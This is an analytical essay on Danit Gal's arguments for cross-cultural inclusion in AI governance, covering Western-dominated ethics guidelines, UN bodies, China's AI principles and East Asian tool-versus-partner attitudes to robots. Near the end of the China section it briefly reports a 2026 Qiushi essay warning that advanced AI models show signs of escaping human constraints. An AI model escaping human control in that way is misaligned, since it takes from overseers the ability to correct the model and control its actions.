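# Danit Gal on cross-cultural cooperation and inclusiveness in AI governance

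## Danit Gal's work and the question of who writes AI principles

AI ethics principles are published lists of values, such as fairness, privacy and safety, that governments, companies or professional bodies say artificial intelligence should respect. Most are voluntary. They are part of AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Danit Gal is a researcher on technology ethics and governance who has worked in China, in Japan and at the United Nations. She argues that international rules for AI need real engagement with ways of thinking from outside the West, and her essays concentrate on East Asia. Her argument rests on the observation that many of these lists are meant to apply everywhere, but most come from a small number of countries.

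### Where the principles come from

Lists of AI principles multiplied in the second half of the 2010s. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin and colleagues, 2019) identified 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, together about two fifths of the total. Japan was next with four, and was the only Asian country among the six largest sources. According to a summary of the review in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, 88% of the documents dated from after 2016. Private companies wrote 22.6% of the documents and government agencies 21.4%, compared with 10.7% for universities and 9.5% for intergovernmental organisations.

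A larger inventory by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch held 167 guidelines in 2020. Ziesche (2023), in *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics*, points out that only 15 came from Asia and one from Africa. Asia has more than half of the world's people but produced 9% of the guidelines. This regional split is probably dated, since the total has kept growing (Ziesche cites a 2022 review of 200 guidelines). It is also a crude measure, because a start-up's web page counts for as much as a government's policy, and an inventory compiled in Europe may well miss documents that exist only in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Still, the imbalance is so large that correcting for these problems would be unlikely to reverse it.

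Ziesche argues that where a list of values comes from matters, because guidelines tend to reflect the values of the region where they were written, and not all values are universal. Research on fairness in machine learning has concentrated on race and gender, because those are the injustices Western researchers know best. In India, a system could pass every test for race and gender bias and still discriminate by caste or religion.

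An obvious objection is that the lists mostly agree. Jobin and colleagues reduced their 84 documents to eleven overarching values. Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of the standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), said in Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), the transcript of an online conference on AI governance, that the many sets of AI principles "look all very similar". Ziesche's own findings lend the objection some support. Of ten concepts from Buddhist, Hindu, Islamic, African, Chinese, Indian, Japanese and Māori sources, he judged seven fully compatible with Western AI ethics and three partially compatible.

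But ideas can be compatible with the Western lists and still be missing from them, as Ziesche thinks most of these are. Regulators and engineers cannot apply a value that nobody wrote down. Ziesche's sorting is also one author's reading of a hand-picked sample. Agreement on words can also hide disagreement about practice, a problem Gal takes up in her work on China's published principles.

### An early attempt at principles for everyone

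The IEEE, a worldwide professional association of engineers that also sets technical standards, was among the first to try to write ethical guidance for the whole field of AI. In 2016 it started its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which produced the document *Ethically Aligned Design*. The aim was to get the people who build AI systems to weigh ethical values during design.

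More than 150 experts in AI, law, ethics and policy contributed to the first version. Sharma reported in 2017, in *Robots bring Asia into the AI research ethics debate*, that it had nonetheless gained a reputation for relying largely on Western principles. The IEEE prepared a new version that drew on feedback from non-Western countries, particularly in Asia. Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology told Sharma that East Asian countries had so far participated very little in international standards work, although they were among the fastest adopters of the technology.

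Karachalios defended the IEEE by telling Sharma that it wanted designers to build in ethical values, "but we don't say which values to embed". That is probably not entirely true, because anyone who draws up a list of ethical concerns for designers has already picked some concerns over others. This selection is presumably why people noticed the Western tilt.

A better argument for a single text came from Sara Mattingly Jordan of Virginia Tech, who was collating the responses to the document. If every nation or university publishes its own code, she asked, how is a company supposed to sell its products across all of them? This is a problem for anyone who wants more voices in AI governance, because adding authors can easily lead to more codes.

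Raja Chatila, the initiative's chair, said in the Carnegie Council transcript that by 2021 it had led to fifteen standards in development and a certification programme. Karachalios added that many of the standards on subjects such as privacy during the training of AI systems came from people who live and work in China. If he was right, contributors there had by then gained a real share in writing the technical standards. The founding document began with a narrower group of contributors, and commenting on a finished draft gives people less influence than helping to write it.

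### Gal's career

Gal chaired this initiative's outreach committee while she was at Keio University in Tokyo, according to Princeton CITP's profile *Danit Gal*. She also chaired the group behind one of its standards, P7009, on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A fail-safe machine does no harm when something in it breaks, such as a lift whose brakes lock when the cable snaps.

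Before January 2019, Gal held a Yenching scholarship at Peking University and advised Tsinghua University's iCenter on international strategy, both in Beijing. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) described her as a project assistant professor at Keio's Cyber Civilizations Research Center. By then she was also chair of P7009 and an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. The Leverhulme Centre's profile *Danit Gal*, from her Keio years, mentions a study of AI's unanticipated consequences, done for a joint project of Google and the Association of Pacific Rim Universities.

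She then became a technology advisor at the United Nations. According to the OECD's profile *Danit Gal*, written while she held the job, she worked in the office preparing the UN's 75th anniversary and led the work on AI under the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The Secretary-General issued the Roadmap in June 2020, and in March 2021 the chairman of the Carnegie Council event introduced her as a former technology advisor to the UN, so her work on carrying out the Roadmap falls between those dates.

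Carnegie Council's profile *Danit Gal*, undated but written after she left the UN, lists her as vice chair of P7009 and a visiting research fellow at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. It also lists her as a founding editor of the journal *AI and Ethics* and an executive committee member of the Beijing Academy of AI's AI4SDGs Cooperation Network, which is concerned with AI and the UN's development goals. These profiles give no dated post after March 2021, and it is unclear what she does in 2026.

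Gal has helped to run parts of the international AI governance she criticises. She has also worked at universities in two of the three East Asian countries she writes about.

### Her public case for inclusion

In January 2019 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people in every area. Gal moderated a panel there on 6 January. Its title consisted of two questions: where are the opportunities for cooperation at the governance level, and can we identify globally shared goals? The programme in Gronlund (2019), *Beneficial AGI 2019*, lists four panellists: Jason Matheny of IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services; Charlotte Stix of the Leverhulme Centre; Cyrus Hodes of the Future Society, who was also advising the United Arab Emirates'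 minister for AI; and Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute. The conference page lists a video of the session but has no transcript, so Gal's remarks are not available in writing, and the panel's title is not evidence of her views.

In her talk at the 2021 Carnegie Council event, Gal called inclusion the most pressing challenge for international AI governance and blamed its absence on two habits. One is assuming that more participants make agreement harder and the effort less effective. The other is starting with countries that already share values, reaching consensus among them, and then admitting others who agree to align with it. Latecomers end up outside what she called "walled regulatory gardens". She compared this with internet access in developing countries, where in her view closed services had done more to stifle progress than open ones.

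Chatila, another speaker at the same event, described the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 countries launched in June 2020 and four more joined by the end of that year. He said that countries had to agree with the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, in order to join. This is very close to the sequence Gal had just described. She did credit the Partnership, the OECD and the Council of Europe with recent steps to bring in underrepresented experts.

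She instead proposed a decentralised arrangement in which many initiatives coexist, cooperate and give each other's perspectives equal consideration. She said that treating Western norms as international standards is "not just unrealistic; it is unreasonable and risky", particularly for the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

Gal's argument is weakest on the first habit of thought. She called it a misconception that larger groups find it harder to agree, but she offered no example of a large and varied group that had agreed quickly on something specific. In the same talk she conceded that international rules must cover many different values "without being too vague", which is roughly the difficulty that the people she was criticising have in mind. Her decentralised model also leaves Mattingly Jordan's vendor with several sets of rules to satisfy. The talk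 does establish a narrower but still important point, that the order in which countries join affects what they can change, and those that join last can mostly just accept or decline.

### The UN Roadmap and the bodies that followed

The United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) built on the recommendations of a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which the Secretary-General had set up in 2018. The Secretary-General issued the Roadmap under his own name, and Gal's documented role was in implementing it, not drafting it.

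The United Nations text identifies three problems in AI governance. Developing countries are "largely absent from or not well-represented in" the most prominent forums. More than 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles exist, with no common platform to connect them. Public authorities need more expertise before they can oversee the technology. To address these problems, the Secretary-General proposed an advisory body on global AI cooperation, made up of member states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups. It would offer guidance on AI that is trustworthy, safe, sustainable and based on human rights, and could also be a place to compare standards and good practice.

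The Roadmap's concerns and Gal's overlap only partly. The Roadmap divides the world into developed and developing countries, and by that division Japan is not an outsider. Gal's essays raise a different concern, that a rich country with a seat in the OECD and the G20 can take part fully without bringing its own approach to the discussion.

The advisory body took more than three years to appear. The Secretary-General formed it in October 2023. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* explains that its members served in a personal capacity, not as delegates of states or companies. A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created two newer institutions that now continue the body's work.

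One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members will publish an annual assessment of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the project a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for a bloc of developing countries and China, regretted that the matter had gone to a vote and repeated the bloc's demand for a fair part in shaping AI governance.

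Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, chair the panel. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows a very different geographic spread from the 2020 inventory. Eight members come from eight African countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and Japan and South Korea have one each. Counting by nationality somewhat overstates the spread, since four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. The panel assesses evidence and does not draft principles. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's preliminary report, which covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and "cultural and individual flourishing".

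The other institution is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all governments and other interested parties. El Salvador and Estonia co-chair it, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, had earlier counted 118 mostly developing nations as absent from global discussions of AI governance. The UN has 193 member states, so if the attendance figure is right, only about thirty stayed away. Most governments now at least attend, but two days of discussion is far from drafting a text together.

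## China's AI principles and Western misreadings of them

Gal wrote *China's Approach to AI Ethics* (2020) to correct what she calls a Western misconception that China has no debate about AI ethics. The essay was for a collection from Nesta, a British innovation foundation. She says that Chinese AI principles largely match those published elsewhere and that the Chinese discussion enjoys "unprecedented government support". She also says that China is already investigating how to put its principles into practice by exploring how they interact with its own cultural heritage.

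The Chinese government's support is easy to document. It began with the 2017 AI development plan of the State Council, China's cabinet. In March 2019, the heads of the technology companies Baidu and Tencent submitted proposals for AI ethics rules during the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main advisory body. The claim that this support was "unprecedented" is harder to check, because Gal does not compare it with what other governments did. The European Commission, for instance, appointed the expert group that wrote the European Union's guidelines.

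### Three documents from 2019

Gal's evidence that the principles match comes mainly from three documents, all of which appeared within about a month in 2019.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the first, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, in May, with backing from the Ministry of Science and Technology. The document's fifteen points cover research, use and governance. Under these principles, developers should respect privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy, reduce bias, and make systems more transparent. According to Gal's Nesta essay, the document stands out for its practical detail, its links to Chinese philosophy and its long-term outlook. One point encourages research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Gal calls this outlook unique, which is too strong. The Asilomar AI Principles,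 which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, already had a section on superintelligence and other long-term issues.

The second document was a draft pledge for companies and universities. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include China's leading technology firms, released it on 31 May and took comments until 30 June (New America, 2019). Gal singles out Article 10, under which signatories would carry out ethical reviews and gradually build up industry supervision. She thinks this would make enforcement much stronger than is usual for AI principles, "in the event that this joint pledge materialises". Even then, enforcement would be fairly weak, because the pledge contains no penalties and signatories agree only to "accept society's supervision" (DigiChina translation, 2019).

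An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the third document, the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI, on 17 June. Its eight principles include fairness, privacy, safety and shared responsibility, which also appear in Western lists. Gal considers the phrase "human-machine harmony" the document's distinctive element.

### Harmony in Chinese and English

Gal treats harmony (和) as the main exception to the overlap between Chinese and foreign principles. She finds it in two phrases that serve different purposes: "optimising symbiosis" in the Beijing Principles and "human-machine harmony" in the Governance Principles. She considers the second the more direct translation.

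The first principle in the Chinese text of the Governance Principles, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), is headed 和谐友好. 和谐 is the ordinary modern word for harmony, and 友好 means "friendly". DigiChina's translation has "Harmony and friendliness". The committee's own English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has "Harmony and Human-friendly", which specifies that the machines should be friendly to humans. Under this heading, AI should promote 人机和谐, which both English versions translate word for word as "human-machine harmony".

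That rendering keeps the concept and makes clear who is supposed to live in harmony, but it loses the word's political history. "Harmonious society" was the leading slogan of Hu Jintao's presidency, and Chinese internet users began describing censored posts as "harmonised". The full sentence also makes human well-being the goal of AI development and requires AI to conform to human values, but an English reader may take the rendering to mean that people and machines are equals.

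The English text of the Beijing Principles keeps the word "harmony" in the heading "Harmony and Cooperation", so "optimising symbiosis" is not really a translation of 和. The point under that heading is about cooperation between disciplines, organisations and regions, which should avoid a "malicious AI race" and cope with AI's impact in the spirit of optimising symbiosis. On a plain reading, institutions and countries are the parties that need to get along. Yi Zeng, the lead drafter, used the phrase the same way at the launch, telling China Daily that he hoped for cooperation among organisations and countries "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis".

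Gal gives the phrase a wider meaning, in which all forms of life evolve in harmony instead of competing, and which applies particularly to people and machines. According to her endnotes, this explanation comes from an interview with Zeng in March 2019, two months before the document came out. Zeng is a good source on his own intentions, and his slides (Zeng 2020) include the phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis for Human-AI Society". But a foreign reader who had only the published English would be unlikely to arrive at this meaning. "Symbiosis" conveys mutual dependence better than "harmony" does, but because it is a term from biology, it hides the connection with Chinese philosophy.

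Gal describes human-machine harmony as a holistic vision in a world of human-centred AI ethics. This description fits Zeng's work better than the committee's. In *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), Zeng and two colleagues argue that the human-centred vision needs refining because people may not remain the most intelligent beings. The committee's text does not include this idea, and the industry pledge opens by committing to prevent AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position".

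She also says that harmony as applied to ethics is unique to China. Her source is the philosopher Chenyang Li's article "The Ideal of Harmony in Ancient Chinese and Greek Philosophy", so it would have been safer to claim only that China gives harmony an unusual place in AI principles. Gal concedes that the concept had not yet moved from discussion into practice.

The English translations change the meaning of another phrase in the same principle more than they change "harmony". Both say that AI development should respect "human rights", but the Chinese term is 人类权益, the "rights and interests of humankind", rather than 人权, the standard term for human rights. DigiChina translates 权益 as "rights and interests" in the next principle, where it refers to stakeholders. The difference is important because human rights usually include claims that individuals can make against their own government, while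 the interests of humankind need not.

### Four public services

Gal then looked at how China uses AI in four public services, to separate Chinese problems from those that any country would face.

Using AI in health care for 1.4 billion people requires constantly collecting patient data, and leaks have affected tens of millions of patients. Gal considers this a shared problem that China's size makes larger. As an example of bias from abroad, she cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was trained on Western data and gave some treatment recommendations that did not apply to Chinese patients.

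Some AI systems used in education analyse pupils' facial expressions to see how they respond to a lesson. The government's response included amending its law on minors to cover cyberspace, and Gal thinks this response was in line with efforts elsewhere. Rural schools have less access to the technology and fewer teachers to cover what it leaves out. Many countries have a similar divide, but China is introducing AI into schools on an exceptional scale, and Gal expects its solutions to spread to other developing countries.

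Her account of smart cities is much more critical. Residents have their faces scanned to board the underground, sort rubbish and get toilet paper in public toilets. Gal says this creates "a culture of pervasive monitoring", and she mentions the use of facial recognition for racial profiling in Xinjiang, home of the mostly Muslim Uyghur minority. Chinese privacy law protects people's data against abuse by companies but does not limit the government's access. She also describes an automated court that the technology company Alibaba helped to create, and Alibaba is the defendant in most of the court's cases. She presents this conflict of interest as specific to China.

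Western reports have probably been furthest from the facts on social credit. Lewis (2020), in *How China's Social Credit System uses public data for social governance*, explains that the national system consists mainly of shared blacklists and does not calculate scores. The blacklists are above all of people and firms that have not obeyed court judgments, often over debts. Penalties include bans on buying flights and high-speed rail tickets. Between June 2018 and May 2019, authorities added 2.2 million people to various blacklists and removed 1.56 million. A few cities do score residents, but the schemes he studied were voluntary and offered only rewards, such as cheaper underground rides. Gal compares the methods to American credit scoring. She objects that people cannot see how their scores are calculated, which makes errors hard to appeal, and she thinks all countries share this problem.

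Gal concludes that there are more similarities than differences between China and the West, and that "We're all in the same boat, using very similar oars." Her evidence supports this well for leaks of medical data, unequal schools and opaque scoring, but not for surveillance. In most of her examples China has a common problem on a larger scale, but a government with no legal limit on its access to private data is in a different position from one that has to justify each request.

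### Misunderstanding and real disagreement

A Cambridge-led group of researchers argued more broadly in 2020 that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding, relative to fundamental disagreement, undermines trust between East Asia on one side and Europe and North America on the other. Gal was not among them, but they cited her work. Their examples included social credit and data privacy. By then the Chinese government had banned more than 100 apps for misusing personal data, though Western critics often assume that China has little interest in privacy.

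One of their examples is a mistranslation of China's 2017 development plan. The goal in the Chinese text was to make China "a primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030, but some English translations had "the world's primary" centre. Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that China had said it would dominate the industry by 2030. The misreading can easily persist because few Western researchers read Chinese, although Chinese researchers usually read English.

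The Cambridge group expected that clearing up misunderstandings would still leave deep disagreements over the relationship between the individual, society and the state, and over the ties between civilian and military work. But they argued that people can agree on a specific rule while justifying it differently, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. Buddhists and Western liberals, for example, can support the same human rights norms despite having very different views of the human person.

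Critics of this approach say that such agreements may be too thin to mean anything. The group accepted that this can happen, but argued that a norm is stronger when several traditions each have their own substantive reasons for it. This requires the agreement to be about something definite.

They proposed that universities set up joint research projects and exchanges, translate important papers and policy documents, and rotate major conferences between continents. They pointed to the scientists who had helped governments coordinate on nuclear arms control and protecting the ozone layer. The proposals would probably have prevented the mistake about the 2017 plan. They would do much less about a disagreement that both sides already understand, such as, perhaps, the one over state surveillance.

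### Similar words and different practice

Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared the committee's Governance Principles with the EU's guidelines and argued that similar principles serve different aims. In their account, the EU guidelines protect individuals from known harms and set conditions that developers must meet, while the Chinese principles describe an ideal for society and encourage developers to move towards it. They trace the European approach to the Enlightenment and Europe's experience of totalitarianism, and the Chinese approach to Confucian ideas of virtuous government.

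Part of their textual evidence depends on a translation. They contrast Europe's demand that AI be fair with a Chinese aim to eliminate discrimination "as much as possible". That phrase appears in the committee's English version, but the Chinese text has only 消除偏见和歧视, "eliminate bias and discrimination". Another of their examples is stronger, since the Chinese text does ask developers to "continuously improve" transparency, whereas the EU requires it.

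Fung and Etienne's strongest point is about privacy, and it does not depend on wording. European rules protect personal data from both companies and the state, while the Chinese state keeps full access to it. They say Chinese citizens readily accept this because they trust their government. That is too simple. The University of Essex describes several large protest movements in China against AI technologies, especially facial recognition and algorithmic management.

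*The Ideology Behind China's AI Strategy* (Creemers 2020), published in the same collection as Gal's essay, explains the strategy through Communist Party ideology rather than Confucianism. Party ideology holds that objective laws (规律) govern society, and that officials can use science to understand these laws and engineer social order. The 2017 plan accordingly promises better public services and, in the same paragraph, early warning of changes in the public's psychology to maintain "social stability". The word 规律 also appears in the last of the Governance Principles, on respecting the laws of AI development. On this reading, Chinese officials can be sincere about ethics and still see surveillance as part of good government.

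The German research institute MERICS (2021) found that concern for AI ethics in China coexists with mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. Practice can fall far short of the industry pledge, whose Article 9 commits signatories to testing algorithms so that they do not discriminate by race or religious belief. Gal cites a New York Times report on the use of facial recognition to profile a minority, which put the number of face scans at 500,000 in a single month.

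Gal addresses some of this. She names Xinjiang, says that the law does not restrain the government, and describes China as "lagging behind" countries that want stronger privacy. She also writes that differences between countries will become clearer as they move from principles to action, so she does not take similar documents as proof that countries will act alike.

Other parts of the essay are less convincing. Gal says many other countries use facial recognition for racial profiling, but she does not name one with a programme comparable to Xinjiang's. She attributes the limited discussion of bias in China to the country's "largely homogenous population", although more than 100 million people there belong to ethnic minorities. The limited discussion may also have political causes. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI, told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that discussing the use of AI against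 minorities in Xinjiang is "completely off limits" in China. Gal is right that China has a real debate on AI ethics, but it excludes the practice that foreign critics object to most.

### Chinese policy since 2020

Chinese scholars have since written about the gap between words and practice. A Chinese journal issue on AI ethics includes a paper by Yang Jin and Du Yanyong on "ethics washing", meaning ethical commitments that are insincere in motive or empty in effect. In the same issue, Xia's *人工智能伦理治理范式* proposes replacing value alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values, with "value symbiosis" based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. The idea that Gal heard from Zeng in 2019 is still developing, at least in academic work.

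Official policy has put more weight on human-centred language. In 2019, the clause about human well-being and 人类权益 (the rights and interests of humanity) came under "harmony and friendliness". In the Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), which China's foreign ministry published in 2023, the clause comes under 以人为本, "putting people first". This makes harmony look less like a settled alternative to human-centred ethics than Gal's essay suggested.

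Trial measures on AI ethics review in 2026 brought the ethical reviews in the 2019 pledge closer to regulation. An earlier draft of the measures, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, promotes ethics standards at the international, national and industry levels. It also supports platforms for international exchange on standards, which is close to the practical cooperation that Gal and the Cambridge group wanted. How far the measures answer Fung and Etienne's objection depends mainly on whether reviewers can examine and stop the state's own surveillance projects.

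In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Many American and European researchers share this worry. This is a promising subject for the kind of agreement the Cambridge group described, because governments can want to keep control of AI without agreeing on privacy or the proper powers of the state.

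## AI as tool or partner in South Korea, China and Japan

Some Chinese writers who call for harmony between people and machines see the machine as a useful instrument, while others see it as closer to a companion. Gal (2019) traced this difference through South Korea, China and Japan in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, a chapter later published in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020). This account of the chapter is based on Gal's abstract and a detailed summary by Heath (2020) for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

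### The tool–partner spectrum

Gal places societies on a scale from those that treat AI and robots as tools under human command to those that treat them as partners, meaning companions such as friends, carers, lovers or fellow members of society. She based each country's position on its policies and ethics principles, its academic thought and local practices, and its popular culture. She puts South Korea and China in the tool range and Japan in the partner range, and thinks all three are still moving along the scale.

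The idea behind the scale also appears in a talk Gal gave at Princeton while she was at Keio. According to Princeton CITP's abstract, people and their technology have always evolved together, and progress in one drives progress in the other, for better or worse. Gal asked how far this cycle can go once the technology becomes more autonomous. She looked for answers in South Korea, China and Japan because all three were "welcoming robots into their lives and homes". She is more careful in the chapter, where she separates what governments want from what companies sell and what people do.

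### South Korea

Gal places South Korea in the tool range because its policies set people clearly above machines. Her main evidence is the Ethics Guidelines for the Intelligent Information Society, which the National Information Society Agency issued in April 2018. The guidelines make users responsible for regulating their own use, providers for assessing harm to society, and developers for removing bias and avoiding "antisocial" characteristics in AI and robots.

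In the same year, KAIST, a leading science university, published a code of ethics for AI after protests over its alleged work on autonomous weapons. The code's third principle is that AI should follow "both explicit and implicit human intention". If several people are involved, the AI should follow the person with the highest priority or the closest relationship.

Suppose a care robot looks after an old woman who wants to go for a walk, while her son, who pays for the robot, wants her to stay indoors. The principle does not settle whether the son has priority because he pays, or whether the mother is closest to the robot because it is with her every day. Gal objects that the principle could reinforce existing hierarchies and discrimination, even though the national guidelines tell developers to eliminate bias. Closeness is also an odd test to apply to a tool, since people normally ask who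 owns a tool, not who is closest to it.

South Korean television dramas often cast robots as relatives, friends and lovers. The MIT Press Reader's *What America Could Learn From Asia's Robot Revolution* describes a survey comparison in which 92% of Korean participants thought robots should have social roles, while 53% of Americans saw them as tools. This is evidence against Gal's view that South Korea treats AI as a tool, but it doesn't refute it, because the Koreans were also keener than the Americans on robots as assistants, and an assistant can have a social role and still take orders. Her view probably describes South Korean policy better than public attitudes.

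### China

The evidence for placing China in the tool range comes mostly from government and industry. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, was preparing ethical guidelines that Gal expected to be tool-oriented. She also cites a national engineering ethics textbook that puts responsibility before freedom and the group before the individual. These priorities concern how Chinese engineers should treat other people and have little bearing on how they should treat robots.

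Some Chinese researchers want a closer relationship. Under the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, a project led by Yi Zeng, people and AI should show each other respect, empathy and altruism, people should not be biased against machines, and AI should have privacy. Hanniman Huang, whom Gal also cites, proposes treating AI and robots as a new species that could eventually join human society. Gal counts Zeng's project as academic thought, but Zeng also led the drafting of the ministry-backed Beijing Principles, so her first two kinds of evidence overlap in China.

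Gal's examples from everyday life vary in strength. Xian'er, a robot monk that discusses Buddhist scripture, has more than a million followers on social media. Gal connects it with the Chinese Buddhist idea that everything can be cultivated towards enlightenment, but people may follow it because it is funny. XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft modelled on a teenage girl, is better evidence. It had more than 660 million users, and Gal says they often saw it as a friend or love interest.

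### Japan

Japanese policy has also moved towards treating AI as a tool, with official warnings about depending too much on it. Gal still places Japan in the partner range because of its research, customs and entertainment. Generations of Japanese children grew up with the friendly robots Astro Boy (1952) and Doraemon (1969).

SoftBank marketed its humanoid robot Pepper as a friend, sibling, entertainer, carer and possible love interest, and Pepper has also worked as a Buddhist priest. Some owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo have held religious rites for it when it broke down. Gatebox, from the Japanese company Vinclu, is a home assistant that appears as a hologram of a young woman and is designed to act as the owner's wife. Gal calls Gatebox a "rare edge case".

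### Who represents East Asia?

If an international body asked these three governments for the East Asian view of AI, all three would probably answer that AI is a tool that should serve people, and a European government would say much the same. The body would learn nothing about Zeng's ideas or Aibo's owners, and it might well conclude that there was no difference to discuss. This usefully adds to Gal's case for inclusion: giving every government a seat is not enough, because views differ within East Asia and within Japan itself.

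Popular culture, Gal's third kind of evidence, is a poor guide to whether a country sees AI as a tool or a partner. She cites screen romances between people and robots from all three countries, including China's *Robot Boyfriend* and Japan's *Absolute Boyfriend*. If the same plot is popular at both ends of the tool-to-partner spectrum, it cannot show where a country falls on it. Hollywood made *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, but few people would place the United States in the partner range because of it.

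Films can also reflect a foreigner's idea of a place. *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (2025) discusses *The Creator*, a blockbuster in which a British director set the coexistence of people and intelligent machines in Southeast Asian landscapes. Products are slightly better evidence, because people have to pay for them. White and Katsuno report in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* that Sony sold its first 5,000 Aibos in Japan in twenty minutes. This shows enthusiasm among those buyers, but they were a tiny share of a population of well over 100 million.

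### The Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox

Gal uses the term "Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox" for the conflict between calling AI a tool and designing it to seem human. Her abstract uses the term without defining it. The clearest description in Heath's summary concerns China, where AI can be an "intelligent tool but designed with the characteristics of a desirable partner".

The conflict arises because a human voice, face or personality makes a product more appealing and encourages people to become attached to it. A government can still classify the product as a tool, but people no longer use it as one. Principles about keeping humans in command are also harder to apply when the user cares about the machine's approval.

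Gal is also concerned about female objectification. Designers often give these tools feminine characteristics, as with XiaoIce and Gatebox. The paradox makes this worse because the product both looks like a woman and obeys like an appliance. In December 2020, soon after the handbook came out, a controversy began in South Korea over Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Some users exchanged tips for getting it to talk about sex. According to Asia Business Daily's *Is Korea Ready to Transition into the AI Era Like This?*, the controversy underscored the need for AI ethics.

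In Gal's abstract, "antisocial" development is the broader category that includes both of these issues, though Heath lists it as a third. She seems to have taken the word from the South Korean guidelines. It reflects a fear that people who get used to social robots will value human relationships less. In *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, a study of seven South Korean AI ethics charters, Hwang and Park made human alienation one of their three categories of threat. If Gal did borrow the term, she was applying an Asian government's standard to the whole region, including South Korea itself. She wants to see more of this kind of exchange.

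Gal calls it "clear" that both problems count as antisocial. This is easier to accept for objectification than for human-like design in general, because some human-like robots may benefit people.

### Animism and its critics

Gal attributes the rites for broken Aibos to animism. In Shinto, spirits can dwell in objects, and in Japanese Buddhism, objects can share the Buddha's nature. Scholars call it techno-animism when such beliefs extend to machines, a term Gal lists among her chapter's keywords.

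Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), traces the word to a 1983 essay by Takuji Okuno, but the idea dates back to at least 1973, when Tadao Umesao told industrial designers in a Kyoto lecture that gods had begun to live in machines. He cited as evidence the New Year decorations that people put on their cars.

Kureha points out that believing an object has a soul is different from being friendly to it. Someone who hits a faulty television treats it as a living thing, but not kindly. In Japanese folklore, old tools that acquire souls sometimes curse people.

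The evidence on souls gives Gal some support. In the surveys Kureha reviews, Japanese students were more likely than European or American students to say that objects can have a soul. The evidence on friendliness does not:

- In an online survey of seven countries, Americans were the most positive about robots, and the Japanese were less positive than the researchers had expected.
- Japanese university staff rated robots more favourably than American staff did when asked directly, but a test of automatic associations found no difference.
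- Japanese and European students had similarly positive attitudes, although the Japanese had a stronger preference for robots that look human.

These studies are more direct evidence of attitudes than a cartoon is, but they date from 2007 to 2014 and relied heavily on students and academics, so they are a poor guide to how people feel about today's chatbots.

Kureha also disputes the techno-animist assumption that the Japanese lived in harmony with nature and later extended this to machines. They cut down so many trees that bare landscapes were widespread by the early modern period. The forests survived because the shogunate and the villages restricted felling and replanted, for practical reasons.

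Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, calls techno-animism "a belief about belief", meaning what outsiders think the Japanese think. He argues that the story of an ancient animism beneath modern technology repeats the government's branding of Japan as a robot kingdom. In the early 1980s, factories held consecration ceremonies for industrial robots, but stopped once robots were no longer a novelty. The people behind a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery told an Australian journalist that they had it for practical reasons, since it never missed an anniversary and the service was free.

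Gygi thinks people come to feel that a particular object is alive by interacting with it, especially when it does something unexpected. At one owners' meeting, an Aibo stopped in front of a paper screen, looked around and pushed its head through. An engineer would have blamed a sensor, but the owner saw a mischievous personality. This could happen anywhere, and many drivers have accused a car of breaking down on purpose.

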